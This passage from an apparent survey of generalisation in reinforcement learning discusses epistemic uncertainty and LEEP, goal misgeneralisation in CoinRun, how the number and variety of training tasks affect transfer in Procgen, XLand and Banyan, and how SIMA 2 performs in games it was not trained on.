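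Similar failures occur in robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) finds that one such model, π0.5, still succeeds after many changes in wording and appearance, but performs the old task when the instruction contains a new verb. Success after changes in wording and appearance is weak evidence of understanding, because a memorised movement also succeeds when the correct action stays the same. The paper proposes adding training examples in which one instruction requires different actions in different scenes. In *APT* (2026), two other models, OpenVLA and π0, had a 0% success rate under two changes that made the instruction matter. Training the part of the model that produces movements before adding language improved the results.

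### Uncertainty that training hides

In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that a limited number of training levels can turn a fully observed problem into a partially observed one. The agent may be able to see everything it needs, but it has not trained on enough levels to learn how to interpret what it sees.

Suppose that each level has two doors and a symbol that determines which one opens. An agent trains on 200 levels and learns the correct door for every symbol in them. In new levels the symbols are unfamiliar, so the agent cannot use them. The left door opens in half of these levels and the right door in the other half. Three policies then solve the following shares of new levels:

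| Policy | Within one try | Within two tries | Within three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always try left | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Toss a coin at every try | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Switch after a failure | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Ghosh and colleagues express the general case as an average over every version of the environment that fits what the agent saw in training:

expected test return of π = Σ P(*M* | *D*) × *J*(π, *M*)

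*D* is the training experience, *M* is one version of the environment that is consistent with it, and *J*(π, *M*) is the return of policy π in that version. The door example has two versions, each with probability 1/2. If opening the correct door within two tries earns 1 point, always trying left has an expected return of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2, and switching doors has an expected return of 1. The equation holds if the probabilities correctly describe how likely each version is, given the training levels. The problem is partially observed because the agent cannot observe which version it is in. They call it an epistemic POMDP because the agent lacks this knowledge.

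### Why ordinary training need not teach switching

The three door policies differ only after a failure. On its training levels, a fully trained agent always opens the correct door on the first try, so switching earns no additional reward. Switching may help early in training, but that advantage disappears as the agent learns the symbols.

Ghosh and colleagues showed this with pictures of clothing. The agent sees one picture and has up to 20 guesses to name the type of garment, losing a point for each wrong guess. They trained it on 10,000 pictures with a standard algorithm, DQN. On new pictures, it was either right on its first guess or repeated the same wrong answer until it ran out of guesses. Two variants performed equally well in training but better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other worked through the remaining answers from most to least likely.

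Giving an agent memory does not ensure that it will succeed on new tasks, because it can use the memory to recognise training levels. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent with memory that was trained on 128 mazes without being able to see the walls or the goal. It solved 85% of the training mazes but did about as well as a random policy on new ones, probably because it bumped into walls until it could tell which training maze it was in, then followed the route it had memorised. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which had too many training tasks to memorise, did learn to try something else after a failure.

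Sometimes the best policy for new tasks is worse than another policy on every training task. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. After enough practice, it reads the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so using the map scores higher in training. If it can read only 80% of the maps of new zoos correctly, looking through the windows would work better there, but its training scores don't show this.

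### Acting on disagreement

An agent without memory can still avoid repeating the same mistake forever by acting at random when it is unsure. For the guessing problem, Ghosh and colleagues show that such an agent should choose each answer with a probability proportional to the square root of the probability that it is correct. If the left door is 80% likely to be correct, the agent should try it two times out of three, since √0.8 is twice √0.2. It then makes 0.8 wrong tries on average, compared with 1.0 if it tries left 80% of the time. An agent with memory that tries left first and switches after a failure would average only 0.2.

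Adding randomness to every choice can be harmful. Suppose an agent faces ten turns in a row, and the exit requires going left at all of them or right at all of them, but the agent doesn't know which. A policy that picks a direction at random at the first turn and keeps to it succeeds in half of its attempts, while one that picks at random at every turn succeeds in one out of 1,024.

Their proposed remedy, LEEP, is meant to make the agent act randomly only where it is uncertain. It trains four policies, each on its own random sample of the training levels. Where the levels do not determine which action is right, the policies may disagree. LEEP combines them by giving each action the highest probability that any of the four assigns to it, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. If one policy chooses left with probability 0.9 and another chooses right with probability 0.9, the combined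 policy chooses each half of the time. If all four agree on left, it nearly always goes left. During training, a penalty keeps each policy close to the combined one. In the door example, LEEP would produce the coin toss rather than the switch, because its policies have no memory.

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games in which agents typically do much worse on new levels than on training levels. With 200 training levels, LEEP scored higher than standard PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same on BigFish. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's test score fell during training to below that of an untrained, random policy, while LEEP's did not. An ensemble without the penalty helped less, so the gain did not come only from using four networks. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a few policies represent the agent's uncertainty only crudely.

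Zisselman and colleagues later got less favourable results when they ran LEEP on all 16 Procgen games. Its test scores were higher than PPO's on Maze, Heist and BigFish, but lower on the other 13, including Dodgeball. In many of these games, LEEP had not learned the training levels well either. In StarPilot, for instance, it scored 5.3 on them and PPO scored 29.0. LEEP divides the same amount of experience among four networks, which may explain part of the difference. The poor results are therefore stronger evidence of LEEP's drawbacks than of a flaw in the uncertainty argument.

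Zisselman and colleagues also used disagreement, but replaced random actions with a policy trained only to visit as many different situations as possible. They trained ten other policies to earn reward. When enough of the ten agree on an action, the agent takes it. Otherwise the exploring policy takes over for a few steps, which may bring the agent to a place where enough of the ten agree. With 200 training levels, this raised the success rate on new levels from 56% to 83% in Maze and from 24% to 74% in Heist.

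The method works because exploration carries over well to new levels. In Maze, the exploring policy had a generalisation gap of 1.7%, compared with 38.8% for a policy trained on the game's reward. However, exploring requires mistakes to be reversible. A racing drone that tries the wrong direction may not get a second attempt, and the XLand agent could not try again after it fell into a chasm. This may be one reason adding memory to the drone-racing generalist lowered its combined score by 13%. Green and colleagues give the simpler explanation that the gate positions already contain nearly all the information the policy needs.

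### Demonstrators who do not know the answer

Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, tested the same argument on agents that learn by imitation. They had people play Procgen mazes while seeing only their immediate surroundings. These players had to search, and in one set of mazes they averaged 51.6 steps, compared with 28.6 for players who saw the whole maze. The network trained on each group's play received the full image in both cases, so only the behaviour it copied differed.

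Both networks did well on the training mazes, but the one that copied the searching players did better on new mazes. More than doubling the number of ordinary demonstrations, to match the total number of steps, did not eliminate the difference.

They repeated the test with a robot arm that inserts pegs into matching holes. The training shapes were a square and a star, and the test shapes were a plus sign and an ellipse. After training on ordinary demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 20% of attempts with the plus sign and 17% with the ellipse. These rates were 100% and 96% when the demonstrators could not see the shape of the hole.

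Their theoretical analysis gives a limit on the error with new tasks, part of which grows with

√(*I* / *m*)

where *I* is the amount of information about the task that the demonstrator uses and *m* is the number of demonstrated tasks. Halving *I* reduces this part as much as doubling *m*. The other parts include the cost of the demonstrator's own mistakes, so hiding too much is harmful. When the researchers added heavy noise to the demonstrators' images, the demonstrators succeeded only 58% of the time and the robot also did badly.

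An ensemble can also improve the agent's guess. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) trained several new networks to copy a finished agent and averaged their outputs (*How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*). When the networks learned from varied data from the training levels, their average generalised significantly better than the original agent. This can make the first choice of door more accurate, but it does not teach the agent what to do if that choice fails.

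More training levels can also remove the uncertainty, because with enough symbols the agent may learn the rule that connects them to the doors. But if nothing visible indicates which door opens, no number of levels will teach it to choose correctly on the first try. A larger training set still helps by making memorisation impractical, which encourages the agent to learn to search.

### A coin that was always in the same place

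An agent can also move skilfully through a new level but pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

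The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward was correct and the training levels were varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earned exactly the same reward.

The agent could also have behaved this way because it had learned to go to the wall, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that it could walk through. It kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. But the part of the network that predicts future reward made its highest predictions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The network had therefore apparently learned two different wrong goals: moving right in its policy, and reaching the wall in the predictions that had guided the policy's training.

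Agents can also learn wrong goals that don't involve position. In a maze game, an agent trained to reach a yellow line was then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape. In another game, an agent earned reward by opening chests with keys. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then played levels with twice as many keys as chests. There it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

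### Why the score does not reveal the cause

Suppose two agents each get the coin in 55 of 100 new levels. In the remaining 45, the first dies or gets stuck, while the second runs past the coin to the end of the level. Their scores are identical, but the first needs practice in moving through levels and the second needs levels from which it can learn what to aim for. To distinguish them, researchers have to record how each attempt ends, not just whether it earned a reward.

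An agent with the wrong goal can still score fairly well, because the coin is often on the way to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an ordinary trained agent got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent also got it in 55.50%. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and it may have scored higher because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. To account for coins collected by accident, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often, so they may not have ignored it entirely.

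Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test of whether an agent's path is more likely if the agent is pursuing some goal or if it is following a fixed set of reactions. They applied the test in a simple grid world to paths they had generated to represent each kind of failure. The estimated probability of goal pursuit was 0.9999 for a path to the wrong place and 0.07 for a path representing lost ability. However, the test requires a list of possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

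Robots can fail in either way. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, tested vision-language-action models on 50 simulated tasks and found that in unfamiliar situations the models often moved towards the right objective but carried out the action imprecisely. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) describes the opposite problem. If each object is always in the same place, a robot can succeed by going to that place, and its score does not show that it would grasp the wrong object if two objects were swapped.

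### Levels that separate the two goals

A small amount of the right variety in training can correct the wrong goal in CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents ran past it far less often, and more such levels helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, instead spread the coins over the last 20% of each training level, and the agent then found coins anywhere in new levels. Mazes required more variety. An agent trained with cheese in one corner kept relying on the cheese's position until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

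Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why the share of training levels in which the intended goal and a wrong goal require different behaviour matters. Let α be this share, with returns on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is 0.001, the agent is within 0.001 of the best possible training score, and ordinary training may never correct it. Drawing ten times as many levels from the same generator does not change α.

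In three grid-world games, researchers varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the wrong goal called for different behaviour, from 0.001% to 10%. When levels were sampled at random, agents learned the wrong goal until this share reached about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third.

A curriculum can increase the share of training levels that expose a wrong goal. An agent with such a goal has high regret on exactly those levels, so a method that selects for regret will choose them more often. In the game with cheese in a corner, every regret-based method tested led to the right goal when 1% of the generated levels had the cheese elsewhere. In the game with keys and chests, however, ACCEL did worse than random sampling when it had to estimate regret. The estimate depended on the best score the agent had reached on a level, and agents rarely reached a high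 score by chance where chests were scarce.

If every training level has the cheese in the corner, choosing which of those levels to train on cannot teach the agent to seek the cheese rather than the corner. ACCEL, which also edits levels, did produce agents that learned the right goal from such a starting set, but only when its edits could move the cheese.

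## How the number and variety of training tasks affect generalisation

Agents that train on more tasks usually do better on new ones, but the benefit depends on how the extra tasks differ from those already in the training set. The first experiments varied only the number of levels in a game. Later ones varied layouts, goals and rules separately, and some changed the tasks while the agent was still training.

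### How many levels close the gap

Cobbe and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on eight sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels. A ninth agent met a newly generated level in nearly every episode, about 2 million in all. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so an agent with more levels had less practice on each. The deeper of their two networks solved the following shares of levels:

| Training levels | Solved in training | Solved among new levels | Gap in percentage points |
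|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 12.9 |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% | −0.2 |

The number of levels needed also depends on the network. With 4,000 levels, the smaller network still had a gap of 11.8 points.

The number of training levels an agent needs to generalise also depends on the game. In RandomMazes, the agent sees only a small area around itself and has to find the exit of a maze up to 25 cells wide. The gap between training and test performance was still 11.7 points with 16,000 training mazes, and it closed only at about 128,000.

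Extra levels can help even after the gap between training and test scores has closed. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game with several coins in each level, agents trained on 6,400 levels scored 11.7 in training and 11.4 on new levels. With 409,600 levels, both scores rose to about 15.2. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large random set acts as a curriculum, because it includes easier levels where agents learn skills that help on harder ones. The agents had not finished learning after 2 billion steps, so the extra levels may have sped up learning without raising the score agents would eventually reach.

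*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to the 16 games of Procgen, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, training scores also rose once the set was large enough.

In another experiment, agents trained on levels in a fixed order and had to complete each level to reach the next. In most games they became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. Testing the same agents on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

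*Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) found that the generalisation gap in its multi-agent games approached zero at around 1,000 levels. Across all these games, the number of levels required ranges from about 1,000 to more than 100,000, so the number for one game is a poor predictor of the number for another.

### What "more tasks" can mean

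"More tasks" can mean a change in number, variety, relevance or difficulty. Suppose an agent has learned to fetch a yellow sphere in 100 rooms. Another 900 similar rooms increase the number of tasks but add little variety. A game in which the agent has to hide adds variety because it requires different behaviour. The game's relevance depends on the test, since it should help an agent that will later have to avoid an opponent more than one that will only fetch objects. Placing the sphere at the end of a long, winding path makes the task harder without changing the goal.

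In the CoinRun experiments, the same generator made all the training and test levels, so every extra training level was relevant to the test and the average difficulty stayed about the same. In larger task spaces, extra tasks may be irrelevant to the test or change the average difficulty.

### A larger pool for the Adaptive Agent

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* compares agents trained on two pools of XLand 2.0 tasks. The smaller pool had 200 million tasks, made by combining 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, and the larger had 25 billion, made from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. The Adaptive Agents Team trained two agents on each pool, one with a 23-million-parameter Transformer and one with a 75-million-parameter Transformer. All four agents started by imitating the same teacher and trained for 25 billion steps.

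Networks of both sizes scored higher on the test when trained on the larger pool. The gain was greater at the 20th percentile than at the median, so the extra tasks helped most where the agents were weakest. The larger network also gained more, which the team takes as a sign that large networks are especially prone to overfitting a small pool.

The agent that overfit 200 million tasks could not have played most of them. Each task that passed the training filter ran for 30 episodes of at least 75 steps, so 25 billion steps were enough for at most 11 million tasks. If the episodes were of average length, the number was closer to 1.3 million. On that estimate, an agent with the smaller pool saw each world about 300 times and each game about 25 times, always in new combinations. With the larger pool, it saw each world about 25 times and each game two or three times.

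The agents therefore probably benefited from the additional worlds and games, not the additional combinations. The comparison does not show whether worlds or games mattered more, because the team increased both at once. The comparison also used only one training run for each agent.

### Simple tasks limit large networks

The team then compared two pools of similar size that differed in complexity. One combined 50,000 games with 4,000 varied worlds, giving 200 million tasks. The other combined the same number of games with 5,000 starting arrangements of objects in an empty room, giving 250 million tasks. In the empty room, the agent did not have to find its way around obstacles or over uneven ground.

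In the empty room, scores rose with network size up to 42 million Transformer parameters and then fell, while in the varied worlds they kept rising up to at least 75 million. A large number of tasks was therefore not enough to make the bigger networks useful.

The agents in this experiment had different teachers, and the teacher for the empty room came from a lineage of more than six generations. The team says that it cannot separate the effect of the teacher from that of the tasks. Each agent was also tested on tasks from its own pool. If the empty-room tasks were easy enough for a medium-sized network to master, a larger one had little left to gain, although this would not explain why its scores fell. The more varied worlds were also more difficult, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of variety and difficulty.

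Difficult tasks can also need a larger network. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which several agents learned from recordings. As the number of training tasks grew, performance on new tasks rose and then levelled off. In RWARE, a simulated warehouse with complex tasks, performance on the training tasks gradually fell while performance on new tasks kept rising, so training performance alone would have made the extra tasks look harmful. The paper attributes the fall to a network too small for so many complex tasks.

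### Banyan: changing one part of a task at a time

The team tested the Adaptive Agent with its weights fixed. Seth and colleagues built an environment called Banyan to test whether varied training also helps an agent whose weights continue to change as it moves from one set of tasks to another. In Banyan, they could vary three parts of a task independently.

A Banyan agent moves around a six-by-six grid and has to produce a goal object. It can pick up and drop objects, combine two by placing them side by side, or transform one into another. For example, it might combine a red ball with a green key to make a yellow box, then transform the box into a blue star. The agent sees the whole grid and knows which object it has to make, but does not see the recipe. If it combines the wrong pair, it can lose an ingredient, which ends the episode with a penalty.

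The three parts are:

- The layout, which determines where the walls and objects are.
- The objects, which fill the places in the recipe. A grey ring and a pink cube might replace the ball and the key, with the steps otherwise unchanged.
- The structure of the recipe, which determines how many steps there are and which must come first. A different structure might require two separate combinations before the agent can join their results.

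A new structure is the hardest of the three tests because it requires a new order of steps, whereas an agent facing a new layout or new objects can reuse the order it has learned.

### The transfer gap

Seth and colleagues trained an agent on one set of tasks, then switched to another. They measured the effect of the switch with the transfer gap:

Δ*ᵢ* = *S*(start of set *i*) − *S*(end of set *i* − 1)

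*S* is the share of attempts that succeed. If an agent finishes the first set of tasks at 0.90 and begins the second at 0.30, its transfer gap is −0.60. A gap of zero means the agent begins the new tasks at the success rate it had reached on the old ones. As with the generalisation gap, an agent that fails everywhere also has a gap of zero, so the success rates matter too.

In the first experiments, agents trained on one set of tasks and then on a second, for 100 million steps each, regardless of how many tasks each set contained. The researchers varied the number of layouts or objects in the first set from 1 to 10,000, or the number of structures from 1 to 256, and kept everything else the same. The second set always contained new examples of whatever they had varied.

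Increasing any of the three kinds of diversity brought the transfer gap close to zero, both for PPO, which learns a policy directly, and for PQN, which learns to predict the value of each action and chooses the best. PQN also made smaller prediction errors when it first encountered the new tasks if its training had been more varied. This supports the idea that variety leads to knowledge that carries over, although it does not show what that knowledge is.

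Only variety in structure clearly affected how well agents performed on the first set after training on the second. Agents that had practised many structures were much better at retaining or improving their skill on the first set than those that had practised few.

The benefit was smaller in PointMass, a version with continuous movement in which the agent collects objects by bumping into them. Increasing the number of object assignments from 1 to 1,000 reduced the gap from about 0.95 to about 0.5. Even with the most varied training, the agents' success rate fell by about 50 percentage points at the switch.

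### Ten sets of tasks in a row

Seth and colleagues next trained agents on ten sets in succession, again for 100 million steps each. Every set had *n* layouts and *n* of the longest recipes, giving *n*² combinations, along with shorter tasks taken from those recipes. Later sets used new layouts and structures and did not repeat any earlier combination or transformation of objects, so the agent could not rely on memorised recipes.

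At high diversity, the transfer gap was close to zero at every switch. But the agents with the most varied tasks were not the most successful at the end:

| Layouts and recipes per set (*n*) | Combinations per set | Success at the end of the tenth set |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 0.94 |
| 32 | 1,024 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 4,096 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 16,384 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 65,536 | 0.81 |

With *n* = 16, agents' success at the end of each set kept rising, from 0.69 on the first set to 0.94 on the tenth. With *n* = 256, it hardly changed after the third set, going from 0.79 to 0.81.

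Meanwhile, the *n* = 256 agents kept improving on the first set, although they never returned to it. Their success on it rose from 0.77 when they finished practising it to 0.93 after the tenth set, 900 million steps later.

Seth and colleagues conclude that the agents keep refining their knowledge of what all the sets have in common but become worse at learning what is specific to each new one. They suggest a form of primacy bias, in which the features a network learns first shape everything it learns later. Primacy bias is needed to explain the result, because knowledge common to all ten sets should help with the tenth as much as with the first. Training on the sets in reverse order would help test this. If early experience is responsible, the agent should end up best at whichever set came first.

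The fixed amount of training may also contribute. At *n* = 256, 100 million steps allow about 1,500 for each combination, or six full-length episodes, even if the shorter tasks are ignored, compared with about 390,000 steps at *n* = 16. An agent with so little practice on each task has less opportunity to learn that task's particular features. Training for longer on each set would show how much of the plateau this explains, but would not by itself account for the high score on the first set.

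### Attempts to remove the plateau

Seth and colleagues tried three existing methods for helping networks keep learning. The first continually replaces a few little-used units in the network with new ones. In the second, the agent regularly practises an earlier set, which adds 20% to its training. The third gives the network a separate output layer for each set. None of the three restored continued improvement at high diversity. With separate output layers, success fell to about 0.1 at every switch, and the agents also lost the improvement on the first set. Shared output layers therefore seem important for carrying skills between sets.

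The plateau also remained when a Transformer replaced the recurrent memory, and in networks of many different sizes, so it is unlikely that one type of memory or a lack of capacity caused it. These longer experiments focused on PPO because it performed better in them than PQN, so the detailed results do not show whether PQN agents level off in the same way.

They found a similar pattern in Kinetix, using ten successive sets of small random levels. Agents kept improving from set to set when each set contained 256 levels, but plateaued when each contained 65,536. By the end, agents trained on the smaller sets had lost much of their skill on the first set, while those trained on the larger sets had improved on it.

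The Kinetix result is harder to interpret as a response to changing tasks, because the same generator made all ten sets and two random samples of 65,536 levels are likely to be very similar. Moving from one set to the next is therefore almost the same as continuing to train on random levels, and one would expect that extra practice to improve performance on the first set. The plateau could also have a cause other than the changing tasks, such as the noisy updates that Beukman and colleagues found were holding back Kinetix agents.

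Seth and colleagues are cautious about applying their findings more widely. They changed one component at a time, so a combination of methods might work where each alone did not. All three environments are far from real-world conditions. They did not test networks with trillions of parameters, which might learn differently.

Another possible remedy is to train a new network that learns partly from the old one, as XLand's developers did. The new network might avoid the influence of early experience, but it would also copy some of the old network's behaviour.

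Banyan's results are consistent with the Adaptive Agent's. Training on varied tasks can prepare an agent well for new tasks when its weights are fixed, yet leave it less able to master a new set of tasks through further training. The best number of training tasks therefore depends partly on whether the agent will be trained further after deployment.

### Variety in environments and in rewards

Agents may also need variety in more than one part of the task at once. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* using ColorGrid, a game on a nine-by-nine board. Each cell gives a different reward, and the agent should find the best one and stay there. A hidden rule scrambles the positions the agent sees, so a step to a neighbouring cell can look like a jump across the board.

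The agent has six episodes to work out how its movements relate to what it sees and which cell gives the most reward. The 81 cells can be scrambled in 81! ways, so there are more than 10¹²⁰ possible environments, each of which can have any number of reward patterns.

Grigsby and colleagues varied the number of scramblings and the number of reward patterns in training separately. Adding either improved performance on new tasks, but closing the gap between training and test performance required many of both. A likely reason is that an agent can memorise whatever stays the same. If it always trains with one scrambling, it can memorise that scrambling and will do badly on another. If the rewards never change, it doesn't need to learn how to search for the best cell.

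The total number of tasks does not show how many scramblings and reward patterns they include. A set of 10,000 tasks could combine 100 scramblings with 100 reward patterns, or a single scrambling with 10,000 patterns. The ColorGrid results suggest that the first set would better prepare an agent for tasks where both the scrambling and the reward pattern are new. The agents in this experiment learned from recordings of random play, which Grigsby and colleagues consider slightly unfair to the method. Agents that collect their own experience could therefore need fewer scramblings and reward patterns.

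Experiments with a simulated two-legged walker showed a similar limit. Agents trained on 10,000 versions of its body, with different limbs, joints, motors and friction, but were rewarded only for walking forwards. This variety of bodies did not teach an agent trained in the standard way to pursue a different goal. It failed to respond when researchers instead rewarded walking backwards, crouching or walking in a crouch.

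Their method, MetaBFM, addresses this by also training the agent to pursue many goals for which nobody has written a reward. In a new task, the agent uses the rewards it receives to estimate which goal applies. On the three new walker goals, it kept improving well beyond the two episodes per task used in training. On the 45 types of Meta-World robot-arm task it had practised, however, it did only about as well as standard training, and it failed on the five types held out.

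### What theory says about irrelevant tasks

Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, derives an upper limit on how much an agent's average return can fall between its training tasks and a target set. In simplified notation, the limit is

fall in return ≤ [√(2*D*) + √(2*I*₁/*n*) + √(2*I*₂)] / (1 − γ)

where *n* is the number of training tasks, γ is the discount factor, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

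*D* measures how much the training tasks differ from the target tasks. Liu shows that it can be divided into differences in starting states, dynamics and rewards. The last two count once for every step because they can affect the agent throughout the task. Adding more tasks from the same generator does not reduce *D*, so this part of the limit stays the same if the generator never produces what the test requires.

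*I*₁ measures how much the agent's general knowledge depends on the particular tasks in its training set. Its effect normally shrinks as *n* grows, which fits the narrowing gaps in CoinRun. *I*₂ measures how much the agent's adapted policy depends on the details of each task, averaged over all tasks. Its effect can remain even with infinitely many training tasks, because an agent always has to adapt to each task.

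The formula is more useful for identifying these influences than for predicting scores. With rewards between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the formula's limit adds no information once *D* reaches 0.5. If an action always leads to one place in training and always to another in the test, *D* is infinite.

Liu also considers an agent that trains on a broad set of tasks but later has to perform only a few of them. In this case, the limit depends on the number of relevant training tasks, so increasing the total may not improve it. If 100 of 1,000 training tasks are relevant, adding 9,000 irrelevant ones still leaves only 100 relevant tasks.

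Liu argues that the limit can even become worse, because it contains a sum over all training tasks divided by the number of relevant ones. This does not quite follow from the paper's definitions. The sum is over pairs of tasks, and a pair with no relevant task contributes zero, so irrelevant tasks cannot raise the total through their number alone. They can affect it only by changing what the agent learns from all its tasks together. That change could be useful, if the extra tasks share some skill with the relevant ones, or harmful.

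Irrelevant tasks also leave an agent with a fixed amount of training less time for the relevant ones, a practical problem that this limit does not account for. Breadth may also add little benefit. Gato learned a new navigation task no better after training on its full collection than after training on similar navigation tasks alone.

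## How far agents transfer to environments they were not trained in

In most experiments so far, the training and test tasks came from the same simulator. A policy that plays new XLand games well may have learned something about pursuing goals in general, or only something about XLand. To find out which, researchers have to test the agent in an environment built by somebody else, which was not practical with the 2021 and 2023 agents.

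### Why an XLand agent cannot simply play another game

The XLand agent cannot be tested on a task such as collecting wood in Minecraft without changing its inputs and outputs. Its network takes in images from XLand's camera and a goal written as a combination of facts about the XLand world, and it outputs XLand's actions for moving, looking, grabbing and using a gadget. Minecraft's images are easy to resize, but the network has no action for opening an inventory, and no combination of XLand's facts means "collect wood".

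To test an XLand agent in Minecraft, a researcher would have to attach new inputs and outputs to its network and train them. The result would then measure how well the agent performs after fine-tuning rather than on its first attempt. A low score could mean that the new parts had learned too little, even if the skills the agent learned in XLand were useful in Minecraft.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) treats the observations and actions available to an agent as part of its embodiment, along with a robot's sensors and motors. In these terms, XLand varies the world and the task but keeps the embodiment fixed. To move between environments, an agent needs either training on several embodiments or one embodiment that all the environments share.

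### A keyboard, a mouse and written instructions

People play almost every computer game with the same screen, keyboard and mouse, and they understand goals put into words. DeepMind's SIMA agents use this interface. SIMA 1 (2024) followed short instructions such as "Go to the campfire" in a range of 3D games. *SIMA 2* (DeepMind's SIMA Team, December 2025) introduced its successor, a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, which is a small, fast model in Google's Gemini family.

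SIMA 2 receives the game's images and a written instruction, but has no access to the game's internal data. It outputs text in a fixed format, which a program converts into key presses, clicks and mouse movements. Because goals and actions are both text, the network needs no new parts for a new game.

Pretraining on language also widens the range of goals the agent can interpret. SIMA 1 learned language from scratch, so its vocabulary was limited to the words in its gameplay recordings. SIMA 2 follows instructions in French or Chinese, although all its gameplay training was in English. When a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it inferred that this meant the red one.

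### How SIMA 2 learned to act

SIMA 2 trained in three research simulators (Construction Lab, Playhouse and WorldLab) and seven commercial games (Goat Simulator 3, Hydroneer, No Man's Sky, Satisfactory, Space Engineers, Valheim and Wobbly Life). Only Space Engineers is new since SIMA 1.

Most of the data are recordings of people playing. In some, one person gave live instructions and another carried them out, while in others, players described their actions afterwards. Gemini Pro, a larger model, added written reasoning and dialogue to a small number of these recordings. The agent first learned to imitate this material and was then trained with reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, only in the training environments.

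The team mixed ordinary, non-game data into the imitation stage so that the model would keep its other abilities. It kept most of them, but after all the training it scored 8.4% lower than the original Gemini model on a coding test, 15.4% lower in mathematics and 19.5% lower in science.

### Scoring, and results in familiar games

The SIMA Team scored tasks in three ways. In the research simulators and Minecraft, a program checked the game's internal state, for example whether a cube had left the floor. Programs can rarely access the internal state of commercial games, so in those a program looked for signs on the screen, such as the message that appears when a player picks something up. Where neither method worked, five people judged a recording.

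Some tasks have stricter conditions, such as requiring a message to stay on the screen for several seconds or the agent to stop acting once it has finished. Accidental successes are therefore less likely to count, whereas in XLand a single lucky time step counts as participation.

When started in the training environments from situations absent from the training data, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and nearly as often as experienced players. The players had the same time limits as the agent, some as short as three seconds, and did better without them. The gap between SIMA 2 and the players was largest in combat and in gathering resources. Hunting a deer in Valheim, for instance, requires approaching quietly from downwind and then attacking very quickly.

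### ASKA and Minecraft

The team measured transfer on two games that SIMA 2 had not trained on, ASKA and Minecraft. In ASKA, the player builds and runs a Viking village. The Minecraft test uses 50 kinds of task from the MineDojo collection, such as harvesting coal or fighting a zombie, each with 15 starting configurations.

SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in both games. In ASKA, SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up an object right beside it. SIMA 2 recognised a campfire drawn in an unfamiliar style and navigated new menus by reading them.

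In Minecraft, SIMA 1 completed only two kinds of task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 completed 26. This count reflects breadth more than reliability, because an agent that harvests coal in one configuration and fails in the other 14 apparently still gets credit for harvesting coal.

For comparison, the team recruited people who played video games but had never played Minecraft or ASKA, and gave them written instructions on the controls and basic mechanics. The team counted only first attempts, because the players were no longer beginners after two or three tasks. They succeeded on about 19% of a sample of 16 Minecraft tasks and 32% of 25 ASKA tasks. The team concludes that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a person new to the game.

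The team also warns against reading too much into this comparison, because people tended to fail by running out of time, while the agent failed by exploring badly. Longer time limits might therefore help people more than the agent.

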